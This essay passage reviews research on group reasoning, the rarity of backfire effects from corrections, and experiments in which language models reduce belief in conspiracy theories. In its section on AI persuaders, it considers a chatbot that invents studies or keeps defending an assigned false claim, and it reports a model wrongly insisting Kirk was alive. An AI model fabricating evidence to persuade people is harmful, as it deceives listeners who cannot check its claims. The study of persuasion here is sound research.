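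In other experiments, confidence mattered more. In one that Trouche and colleagues cite, pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. In another experiment, people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they were unsure. Some of them may have guessed it, which is easy when a problem offers only a few answers, and so had no argument to give.

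Guessing can't explain every exception, though. Trouche and colleagues also gave French ten-year-olds a puzzle based on an old one about a horse trader. In a common version, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but many people say $10. In 13 groups, at least one child had solved the puzzle and could explain the answer, but only 8 of those groups adopted it. The researchers suggest that the children who had the right answer found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

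### Problems with a demonstrable answer

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale. It runs from what he called intellective tasks, which have an answer that someone can show to be right, to judgmental tasks, where the group can only try to agree. In *Group Cognition*, Levine and Smith (2013) put algebra problems near the intellective end, and mock jury verdicts and questions of attitude near the judgmental end.

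Laughlin and Alan Ellis listed four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

- The group agrees on a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic or logic.
- It has enough information to reach the answer within that system.
- Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognize a correct solution when they see one.
- The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

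The selection task meets all four conditions. A jury often fails the second, because the evidence may not settle what happened. When the conditions hold, groups tend to follow a pattern called "truth wins", in which one correct member is enough for the group to reach the right answer. When the conditions are less fully met, a right answer needs more supporters, and on matters of judgment an answer usually needs a majority.

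*Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) found that the topic matters even when logic determines the answer. The researchers gave Argentine psychology students short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. In the first study, the arguments were about facts, and groups got 78% right, against 71% for the same students working alone. The researchers conclude that these groups are best described by "truth wins", the rule that a group gets the right answer if at least one member has it. But majority rule makes the same prediction whenever most members are right. The two rules differ most clearly when only one member is right, and in those cases the group adopted the right answer 27% of the time. Lucky guesses probably explain some of this, because there were only two possible answers.

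Most of those failures involved an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, such as "All dogs are animals, and some animals have fleas, so some dogs have fleas." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the animals with fleas might all be cats. When everyone already believes the conclusion, they have little reason to look for a flaw in the argument.

In the second study, the arguments were about abortion, which 92% of the participants supported. Groups still did better overall, with 77% right compared with 67% for individuals, but majority rule now fit their correct answers much better than "truth wins" did. Groups were also worse than individuals at spotting invalid arguments for conclusions they disagreed with. Massolo and Traversi suggest that members may have argued about abortion instead of logic, though they call this explanation highly speculative.

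### When discussion strengthens an error

People who already lean the same way tend to hold a more extreme view after talking to each other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization. One explanation is that each member knows a few arguments for the shared view, hears new ones from the others, and hears almost none against it.

The drug example from the previous section shows how this can mislead people who are honest and reason well. Suppose three doctors have each read a different trial of a drug that doesn't work, and by chance all three trials were favorable. Each doctor is 70% sure that the drug works. When they share what they read, they all become 93% sure. A fourth doctor who had read an unfavorable trial would bring them down to 84%.

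Mercier and Sperber accept that discussion strengthens opinions in groups that already agree. They object to calling this a law because it happens when people debate without a disagreement to resolve, a situation they consider artificial. When members disagree at the start, discussion often brings their views closer together. But some groups have to debate even when they agree. Mercier and Sperber give juries and committees as examples, and these groups make important decisions. People also often choose to talk with those who share their views.

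Disagreement doesn't help if nobody has the concepts needed to recognize the right answer. In an experiment with schoolchildren that Trouche and colleagues discuss, groups did worse on a physics problem after talking it over. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. Two children on a merry-go-round complete each turn in the same time, so their angular speed is the same, but the one nearer the rim covers more ground and so has a higher ordinary speed. Trouche and colleagues think the wrong answer may have had the better arguments, given what thirteen-year-olds know. This resembles Alexander's epistemic traps, in which the arguments that are easy to follow favor the wrong side.

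In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than is often thought, and that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to change minds unless they fit what the audience already believes. Asked about gullibility in an interview with ProSocial World (2018), he and Sperber pointed to small groups, in which whoever has the best solution is much more likely to convince the others. That is good evidence about problems with a demonstrable answer, but weaker evidence about politics or medicine, where listeners often can't check a claim for themselves. Caution also doesn't protect people from falsehoods that fit their existing beliefs, because checking a claim against those beliefs won't reveal the error.

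### How a conversation with an AI persuader differs

People in these experiments had roughly equal knowledge, and the problem usually contained all the information they needed. An AI persuader can bring up studies, dates and statistics that the listener has never heard of. If it invents a study, the listener can't detect the invention by thinking harder, whereas she could find a mistake in the selection task that way.

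Group members could also question each other, and most had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Levine and Smith note that people in groups may also want to impress others, win a conflict or keep the peace. Even so, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* says groups do best when their members have common incentives but disagree about something. A person can question a chatbot too, but one instructed to defend a false claim doesn't share her goal of getting the answer right. Group members who argue for a wrong answer also listen to the others. Once they see their mistake, they stop defending it and may help convince the rest, while an AI persuader keeps arguing for its assigned side.

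The written arguments that Trouche and colleagues used are closer to an AI conversation, because readers couldn't reply and knew nothing about the writer. Arguments for the right answer did very well. But the arguments for wrong answers came from people who had made the mistake themselves and mostly repeated the intuition that had misled them. A persuader who knows the right answer could instead look for the most convincing case against it.

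## Do people move toward the evidence when they are corrected?

People care more about their political beliefs, such as those on wars, taxes and vaccines, than about which cards to turn over in the selection task, and they usually can't check those beliefs just by thinking harder. After 2010, many researchers and journalists came to think that correcting such a belief could strengthen it. Larger experiments have since found that people usually move toward the correction, though the change is often small or brief.

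### How the backfire effect arose

A backfire effect occurs when a correction makes people believe the corrected falsehood more strongly. The best-known case comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In the fall of 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. The article quoted a line from a real speech, in which Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. A randomly chosen group of the students also read about the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active program to make them just before the US invasion. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them before American troops arrived.

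Among conservatives, 32% of those who hadn't read the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue in their heads against unwelcome information and can end up with more reasons for their view than they started with. They doubted that distrust of the media could explain the result, since a conservative who distrusted the article could have ignored the correction.

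However, only 33 of the students were conservatives, and the difference would have disappeared if four or five of them had answered differently. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simplified version in the spring of 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. They suggest that the war may have mattered less to conservatives by then, that the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, or that the new wording changed the result.

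The researchers found a second backfire in 2006, on the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Agreement among conservatives was 36% without a correction and 67% with one, but this group was also small, at 60 people. They also tested a correction of the belief that Bush had banned stem cell research, which they expected to be more common among liberals. The correction reduced this belief among moderates and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals.

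### What larger tests found

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They included polarized issues where a backfire seemed most likely, but concluded that none of their corrections triggered one. Their 2016 draft, which covered 36 issues, had found one backfire, on the Iraq weapons claim (Poynter, 2016). Corrections had a statistically significant effect on 96% of issues among moderates, 85% among liberals and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018).

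Some of the backfires in smaller studies probably came from the way researchers measured belief. Suppose you ask someone with no settled view whether Marmite, a British spread, is made mainly from meat. She rates the claim 2 out of 10 today and 4 out of 10 three weeks later. If she read a correction in between, the increase looks like a backfire, although it might have happened anyway.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured how often people believe a false claim more after it is corrected. In two experiments, 920 people rated 21 false claims and rated them again three weeks later. Only some participants received corrections. In the first experiment, the share of people whose belief in a claim rose by at least two points averaged 13% with corrections and 24% without them. No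 claim in either experiment backfired significantly more often with a correction than without one.

Apparent backfires were most common for the claims that people in the control group rated least consistently. Corrections were no more likely to backfire when people considered the claim important or had believed it strongly at first. An earlier review by Swire-Thompson and two co-authors found that 81% of reported backfires came from measures with a single question, which are usually less consistent than measures with several. Nyhan and Reifler compared separate groups, so changes between a first and second rating can't explain their result. But they relied on a single question and a small subgroup, so chance could have had a large effect on the result.

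Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, agrees that backfires are extremely rare. He points out that only two of the five original experiments produced a backfire. He and Reifler had written only that corrections "can sometimes" increase false beliefs, but journalists often reported a much broader finding. ABC News, for example, summarized the study as showing that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs.

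Nyhan offers other reasons why false beliefs last. Many people never see the correction. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Politicians and friendly media also keep repeating the false claim. In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

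### How large the effect of a correction is

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or about 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Corrections about COVID-19 vaccines had a smaller effect. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) showed 10,600 people false claims, such as that some vaccines permanently alter DNA, sometimes followed by a real fact-check. The fact-checks improved accuracy by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, or about 5 points out of 100. People who were most skeptical of vaccines beforehand changed their beliefs least, but the researchers found no evidence that the fact-checks backfired.

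*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, combined the results of studies with 6,878 people in total and found that corrections reduced belief in false claims, with an effect size (d) between 1.14 and 1.33. To make results from different scales comparable, d divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that the average corrected person believes the false claim less strongly than roughly 90% of uncorrected people do. Nyhan cautions that corrections have smaller effects on real-world politics, and that the averages may be too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

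Researchers dispute the size of the effect for scientific topics. In an earlier meta-analysis, Chan and Dolores Albarracín estimated it at only 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero, and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science had on average failed. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín's team gave the effect of corrections as 0.39 and defended reporting it separately from the persistence of misinformation. An effect of 0.39 means that the average corrected person believes the claim less than about 65% of uncorrected people do.

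Researchers can compare corrected people with people who read the false claim but no correction, to see how much the correction helped, or with people who never read the claim, to see how much of its influence remains. A correction can help a lot and still leave people more misinformed than if they had never read the claim.

In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) uses the science meta-analysis to argue that meta-analytic averages often mean little, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. So the evidence that corrections usually help is stronger than the evidence for any particular average.

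### Why a corrected claim can keep its influence

People may accept that a claim was false and still rely on it. Suppose a news report says a warehouse fire started in a closet full of paint, and a later report says the closet was empty. A reader who remembers the second report may still mention paint when asked why the smoke was so thick. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that the retraction takes away the reader's account of how the fire started without supplying another, and paint would still explain the smoke.

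To detect a false claim's influence on people's reasoning, researchers ask whether people believe the claim and also ask questions whose answers depend on it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) used questions of this second kind. Misinformation from an AI affected people's later reasoning about as much as misinformation from a human. Debunking the AI's claims reduced that influence, but discrediting their source in advance had no clear effect.

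The 2017 meta-analysis also found that much of the influence of false claims persisted after correction, with an effect size of 0.75 to 1.06. More of it persisted when people had come up with their own reasons for the false claim, perhaps because the correction didn't address those reasons. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking reduces false beliefs but doesn't eliminate them, and that it works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong.

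### How long corrections last

Most of the effects in the four-country study were still detectable after more than two weeks. In the vaccine study, Porter and colleagues contacted people again after about two weeks in seven of the ten countries. Compared with people who had seen neither the false claim nor the fact-check, those who had seen both were more accurate by 0.08 points at first and 0.03 points later. About 39% of the gain remained, though the later difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada lost their effect within weeks, according to the review of earlier research in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026).

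Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that belief in corrected claims was still much lower after three weeks. But they did not measure belief immediately after the correction, so they couldn't tell how much of the initial effect had disappeared.

Real events can produce the same pattern. In April 2011, Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate, which disproved the claim that he was born outside the United States. The share of Americans who accepted that he was born there rose immediately, but Nyhan notes that it was back to its earlier level by 2012. Forgetting may have contributed, and so may politicians and commentators who kept repeating the claim. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple prompts designed to remind people of a correction made its effects last longer.

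### Correcting a fact without changing an opinion

Someone can accept a correction but keep the opinion that the false claim seemed to support. Porter and colleagues found no evidence that their fact-checks changed attitudes toward vaccines or made unvaccinated people more willing to get vaccinated. The study was too small to rule out modest effects, especially on willingness to be vaccinated.

Nyhan and Reifler worked with Porter and Wood on a study that corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime. The correction reduced false beliefs about crime whichever candidate people supported, but Porter and colleagues count the study among those in which accuracy improved without a significant change in related attitudes.

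Other results are mixed. In one experiment that Nyhan and Reifler describe, researchers asked college students how much of the national budget went to welfare and how much should, then immediately told some of them the true figure. Those students changed their opinions about welfare. In another study, correcting people's beliefs about the number of immigrants in the United States had little effect on their attitudes toward immigration.

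Keeping the same opinion after a correction can be reasonable. A voter who learns that her candidate was wrong about crime may have many other reasons to prefer him, so one error gives her little reason to switch. But people can also protect an opinion by reinterpreting the new fact. Nyhan cites studies in which people accepted the fact and then assigned blame according to their politics.

### Persuasion in parallel

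In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) examined whether the same evidence pushes opposing groups further apart. A well-known 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper suggested that it does. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read mixed evidence about whether it deters crime, and both groups said they had become more convinced of their original view.

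Guess and Coppock adapted the experiment and randomly varied the evidence. They recruited 683 people with clear views on the death penalty and gave each two research reports. People who read two reports that the death penalty reduces crime believed more strongly in deterrence afterward than people who read two reports that it increases crime. The estimated difference was about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents.

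In another experiment, 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Compared with one video from each side, two videos in favor of an increase raised the preferred minimum wage by about $1.40 among people who already supported an increase and $0.60 among opponents. Two videos against an increase lowered it by about $1.70 among supporters and $0.70 among opponents. A third experiment, on gun control, found mostly small effects, perhaps because it took place shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, when many people had already heard the arguments. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant.

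Coppock calls this pattern "persuasion in parallel", also the title of his later book. If supporters and opponents both move half a point in the same direction, they remain as far apart as before, so information can change minds on both sides without making a country less divided.

Some researchers think motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason toward the conclusion one wants, still plays a large part. The death penalty experiment gives this view some support, because opponents' beliefs about deterrence changed as much as supporters' did, but their attitudes toward the death penalty changed less. Reading two favorable reports rather than two unfavorable ones made a difference of about 0.2 points in opponents' attitudes and 0.7 in supporters'. Opponents may have been protecting their attitude, but the result doesn't settle this, because someone who thinks executions are morally wrong has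 little reason to support them just because they deter crime.

Guess and Coppock also found no backlash when they divided people by party. But they distinguish their results from studies in which people learn where the parties stand, which can move the two parties' supporters in opposite directions. Porter and colleagues suggest that people may accept corrections because they don't care enough about being right about the fact to argue over it. People may resist more when a correction threatens something they care about, such as their place in a group. Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that an average can hide individuals who moved away from the evidence.

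### Why this isn't yet evidence of a truth advantage

Guess and Coppock made up the gun control and death penalty studies that their participants read. The death penalty can't both raise and lower the crime rate, yet participants' beliefs moved toward whichever conclusion the studies they read supported. They had no way to know that the data were invented, like the listener in the drug example who hears about trials that never took place. They followed the evidence they were given, which is different from recognizing the truth.

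Almost all the other experiments tested accurate corrections of false claims. Someone who believed every confident, well-sourced correction would do very well in them, but would be just as easy to mislead with a false one. Experiments in which an AI argues only against conspiracy theories have the same limit. To measure a truth advantage, researchers would also have to "correct" some true claims, using false corrections as detailed and professional as the accurate ones.

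In the four-country fact-checking study, fact-checks lowered false beliefs by at least 0.59 points, while exposure to the false claims raised them by less than 0.07. This difference looks like an advantage for truth, but it may have arisen because the claims were already in circulation. People who had heard them before may have learned little from hearing them again, while the fact-check may have been new to them.

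The vaccine study shows another problem with this comparison. Everyone who saw a fact-check had just seen the false claim, so part of the fact-check's effect was to reverse the claim's effect. False claims lowered accuracy by 0.09 points, and fact-checks raised it by 0.16. However, in the seven countries with a follow-up, people who had seen both were only 0.08 points more accurate than people who had seen neither. In the 2017 meta-analysis, the false information had an effect of between 2.41 and 3.08, which was larger than the correction's. Such experiments often use hypothetical stories, which people have no earlier beliefs about.

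The choice of claims may also favor corrections. Porter and colleagues could test only falsehoods that a fact-checking organization had already answered. Fact-checkers may avoid claims that are hard to disprove, which are the best ones for a persuader to choose.

Researchers have also paid much less attention to true claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) notes that one of the most prominent meta-analyses had planned to include fact-checks that confirmed a claim, but set them aside. It also cites a meta-analysis of 67 articles that found people are worse at recognizing true news than false news. A correction that makes people doubt everything they read would look successful in a study that asked only about false claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024) tested for this with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks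 and other common measures against misinformation lowered belief in false claims but also made people more skeptical of true ones.

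## Why do conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

Psychologists long thought that corrections could hardly weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. One common explanation was that these theories meet a need, such as control, certainty or feeling unusual, which gives believers a motive to ignore the evidence. Past attempts to weaken these beliefs had an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations, according to a meta-analysis that Costello and colleagues cite in their 2024 paper. Their own experiments, in which a language model argued with believers, produced effects of 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations.

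Part of that gap comes from how the effect was calculated. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, and ratings confined to half the scale vary less, which makes the standardized effect larger. But belief still fell by 12 to 17 points out of 100. That is about as large as the effect of Porter and Wood's fact-checks in four countries, even though everyone in the AI conversations already believed the claim.

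### Answering each person's own reasons

Costello and colleagues suspected that people who believe conspiracy theories had rarely heard a good answer to their reasons. One person may think the US government was behind the September 11 attacks because of how a building fell, and another because of who profited. A general rebuttal may address neither reason. A language model has learned something about almost every popular theory, so it can respond to whatever reason a person gives.

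In the first experiment, in January 2024, the researchers therefore asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and to describe the specific evidence or events that had led them to it. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced.

A randomly chosen 60% of the believers then talked with the model about their theory. The researchers instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the theory, and gave it the person's written reasons and rating. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often several hundred words long. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, but the researchers had described it as neutral and hadn't mentioned that it would try to change their minds. The other 40% had a control conversation with it.

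Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, or about a fifth of its starting level. In a second experiment, the researchers asked about conspiracy theories less directly and disabled pasting so that participants couldn't have a chatbot write their answers. The difference was 12.3 points in that experiment and 11.0 in a supplementary study with less attentive survey-takers.

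The conversations also reduced belief in current political conspiracy theories. Belief that fraud decided the 2020 US election fell 10.6 points more than in the control group, and belief in theories about COVID-19 fell 11.8 points more. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the difference was smaller, at 5.8 points, but still statistically significant.

Two months after the first experiment, average belief was within 0.03 points of its level right after the conversation, with a confidence interval of about 2 points either way. Nearly a third of participants had dropped out by then. When the researchers assumed that these people had gone back to their original belief, the groups still differed by 12.7 points. Belief in 15 other popular theories had also fallen, by about 3 points on average, and was still 2.5 points below its original level after two months.

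Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) posted a correction in September 2026 in *Data from*, the public archive for these experiments. It reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. Their revised summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop lasted two months. The more precise estimates, such as 16.8 and 12.3 points, come from the original paper.

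### Accurate claims and true conspiracies

A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims that the model made in example conversations chosen to represent the 11 most common kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. These examples are a small sample of the thousands of conversations, but they suggest that most participants read accurate statements.

Some people had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. The model was told to argue against these theories too. Belief in them didn't fall significantly, and the estimated change was a rise of 6.5 points. The difference in belief change between true conspiracies and all the others was 20.6 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 33.

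This result is limited evidence that argument favors truth, since the same model had the same instructions for true and false claims. True conspiracies made up only 1.2% of cases, or about 26 people at most, and the confidence interval for the change in belief in them ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The model may also have admitted that MK Ultra happened instead of arguing against it. If so, the result would reflect the model's low compliance with its instructions, and wouldn't show how persuasive a determined case against a true conspiracy would have been.

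### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 result left several explanations open. People may have deferred to the AI because they thought it was neutral or knew everything. They may have liked having a patient listener, or been overwhelmed by long, fluent replies. The belief measure could also have exaggerated the change, because the statement people rated often included their own evidence. Someone could lower their rating after conceding one detail and still believe the theory.

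In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested these explanations by changing one aspect of the conversation at a time. The first of their two experiments had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
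| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI had instructions not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed detectably from the standard one. In the brief version, the AI wrote 588 words instead of 1,226 and the effect was no weaker, so people weren't just giving in to the amount of text. A model that only informed people did just as well as the standard one, even though its messages were rated much lower for rapport.

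However, the groups were too small to rule out moderate differences. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect. Announcing the AI's aim, for example, could have reduced the conversation's effect by as much as 6 points or increased it by 2. For each version, the researchers estimated a probability of at least 97% that it kept at least half of the standard effect. So none of the missing ingredients seems to be essential, but any of them could still contribute.

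The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was needed. Some participants read a single message that the model wrote in answer to their stated reasons, and couldn't reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation and 1.4 in the control group. After adjusting for initial belief, the researchers estimated that the single message had 79% of the full conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

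Participants in the AI conversations had already written down their reasons, and the model could answer most of them in one go, whereas people in the problem-solving groups could raise objections until someone answered them.

### What the AI said when it couldn't argue

In the version that failed, the prompt banned "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and any other strategy based on reasons, but still told the model to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings instead. In 91% of its first messages, it asked people to think of those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific, checkable claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

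In this version, the model was mostly unpersuasive, with some odd exceptions. Only 5.7% of people who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version. One exception was a participant who was 85% sure that the government was hiding the truth about UFOs. That participant's rating dropped to 10 after the model remarked that mysteries grow as people retell them, like the stories of hidden treasure that children hear.

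Even 3.8 points may overstate the effect of stories and sympathy. The first experiment had no control group, and in the second the control group's ratings fell by 1.4 points without any debunking. The model also used some reasoning despite the ban. For example, it asked someone who believed in an ancient ruling group to think about how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret.

But the ban may have made the conversation worse in ways that have little to do with evidence. When the researchers asked people why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them, 24% of those in this group complained that it went off topic or stayed superficial, compared with 4% in the other groups. A person who asks about a bullet's path and gets a metaphor about a magic trick may just feel ignored. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt removed several features at once, including facts, sources and precision.

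Belief fell more in conversations where the AI's first message relied more on evidence and rebuttal, or on sources and experts. Rapport and storytelling made no detectable difference. People whose belief had fallen mostly credited the facts, evidence and logic in the replies, and some of those whose belief hadn't changed complained that the AI gave no sources.

A more detailed analysis complicates the explanation suggested by the title *Just the Facts*. A language model split the AI's messages into about 58,000 claims and sorted them by type. Each additional specific factual claim, such as the temperature the steel in the Twin Towers reached, was associated with essentially no further change in belief. But belief fell about 1.5 points more for every 10 percentage points added to the share of claims that reasoned about what would follow if the theory were true. One such claim is that a faked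 moon landing would require thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. Moral and political claims were associated with smaller drops in belief.

These are only correlations, because the model chose its claims to suit each person and theory. Still, they suggest that the effect depended more on whether the argument was relevant than on how many facts it contained. Readers can also assess the argument about secrecy without looking anything up, much as people could check the solution to the selection task. But people can make the same argument against real conspiracies. The CIA kept MK Ultra from the public for about two decades, and during that time someone could reasonably have argued that so large a secret would have leaked.

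### A human expert instead of an AI

The effect does not seem to depend on people regarding machines as impartial, because belief also falls when they think a person is writing. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking with an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. A language model wrote all the replies, sometimes in a more human tone. Belief in conspiracy theories and in other unfounded ideas fell in every group, with no significant differences between them.

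That result rules out a large effect of talking to a machine in particular. But people also tend to defer to human experts, so the experiment doesn't show that the same messages would have worked from a stranger with no credentials. Trust seems to help a little. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the effect grew by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. It was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

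Two other characteristics that might have protected a belief made no detectable difference in the second *Just the Facts* experiment. The conversation worked about as well for people who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory. The effect also didn't clearly depend on how many of their friends and relatives agreed with them, though the difference from the control group was only 7.3 points among people with the most agreement around them. In a new analysis of the 2024 data, people who describe themselves as open to changing their minds responded more.

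### Calling a belief false without arguing

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report published by the Anti-Defamation League, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues chose beliefs that ought to be especially hard to change because they are centuries old and tied to prejudice. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families secretly manipulate world events. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued with one group about their belief and talked with a second group about working from home. A third group only read that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory.

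The conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and 9.3 points more than the bare warning, so the warning alone lowered it by about 4 points more than the chat did. That is close to the 3.8 points from the model that said it thought the theory was false but couldn't use evidence or reasoning. Some of the effect in all these experiments may come from learning that a seemingly knowledgeable source disagrees, and the rest from the arguments. The conversation's larger effect also suggests that participants weren't just lowering their ratings to please the researchers, because the warning made the researchers' view just as obvious.

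The reasons people gave for these beliefs varied widely. Of the claims participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, 60% came from only one person each. Fact-checkers could hardly prepare answers to all of them in advance.

Overall, participants who had the conversations didn't come to view Jews more favorably than the control group did. Among the 266 participants who had started with an unfavorable view, favorability ratings rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the initial reduction in belief remained about a month later. This effect was less durable than the 2024 result, but much of the apparent loss came from the control group, whose belief ratings also fell over that month. The treated group's average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4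 after it, and was 70.3 a month later.

### Theories about events that have just happened

For old theories, a language model can draw on decades of investigations and rebuttals in its training data. If facts are what persuades people, the AI should do worse when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after two attacks: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses covered 472 people who held conspiratorial views about the first attack and 1,042 who held them about the second.

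The researchers used Google's Gemini models, whose training had ended before the attacks, so they put a summary of the news in the prompt. The summary covered confirmed facts, rumors that journalists or investigators had disproved, and open questions, such as the motive of the man who shot at Trump. One comparison group talked with the AI about cats and dogs. Another read a list of 15 facts about the event, with citations.

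The conversations lowered people's belief in their own theories by 7.0 points more than in the cats-and-dogs group after the attack on Trump, and by 7.5 points more after Kirk's death. These effects are smaller than most of those for older theories, as you would expect if evidence matters, but the models and participants also differed. The list of facts lowered belief by only about 1 point each time. Accurate information therefore did little when it wasn't connected to the reader's reasons, though the conversations were also longer and were meant to persuade.

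When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model used facts and logic in a smaller share of its sentences than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution while the facts were unclear, recommended reliable sources or asked the person to reflect. After Kirk's death, when more information was available, it argued much as it did about older theories.

Advice to wait for evidence is sensible, but an AI could give it just as easily if there really were a plot, because in the first days after an event a real conspiracy can look as unproven as an imaginary one. The researchers hope such conversations would fail when a conspiracy is real, at least if relevant evidence is available, but they couldn't test this with either event.

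The conversations had mixed effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had argued with the AI about the first attack had about half the odds of saying the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. In the larger follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

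### Do facts work because they are true?

Together, these experiments make a good case that relevant evidence and argument cause most of the drop in belief, but they can't establish that the AI succeeded because it was right. *Just the Facts* compared a model that could use facts and reasoning with one that could use neither, and never compared true facts with invented ones. It also used a model to count the AI's factual claims, with instructions to include claims "regardless of whether they are true or false", so the link between evidence and belief change would look the same if some of the evidence had been made up.

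A participant usually had no quick way to tell a true detail from an invented one. For example, the fact that a horizontal rod held out the flag on the moon explains something puzzling, but a false explanation might have been just as satisfying. Guess and Coppock's participants changed their minds about the death penalty after reading studies the researchers had made up.

In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the AI mistakenly insisted that Kirk had not been killed. Only seven of these conversations were with believers whose results the researchers analyzed, far too few to measure how persuasive the error was.

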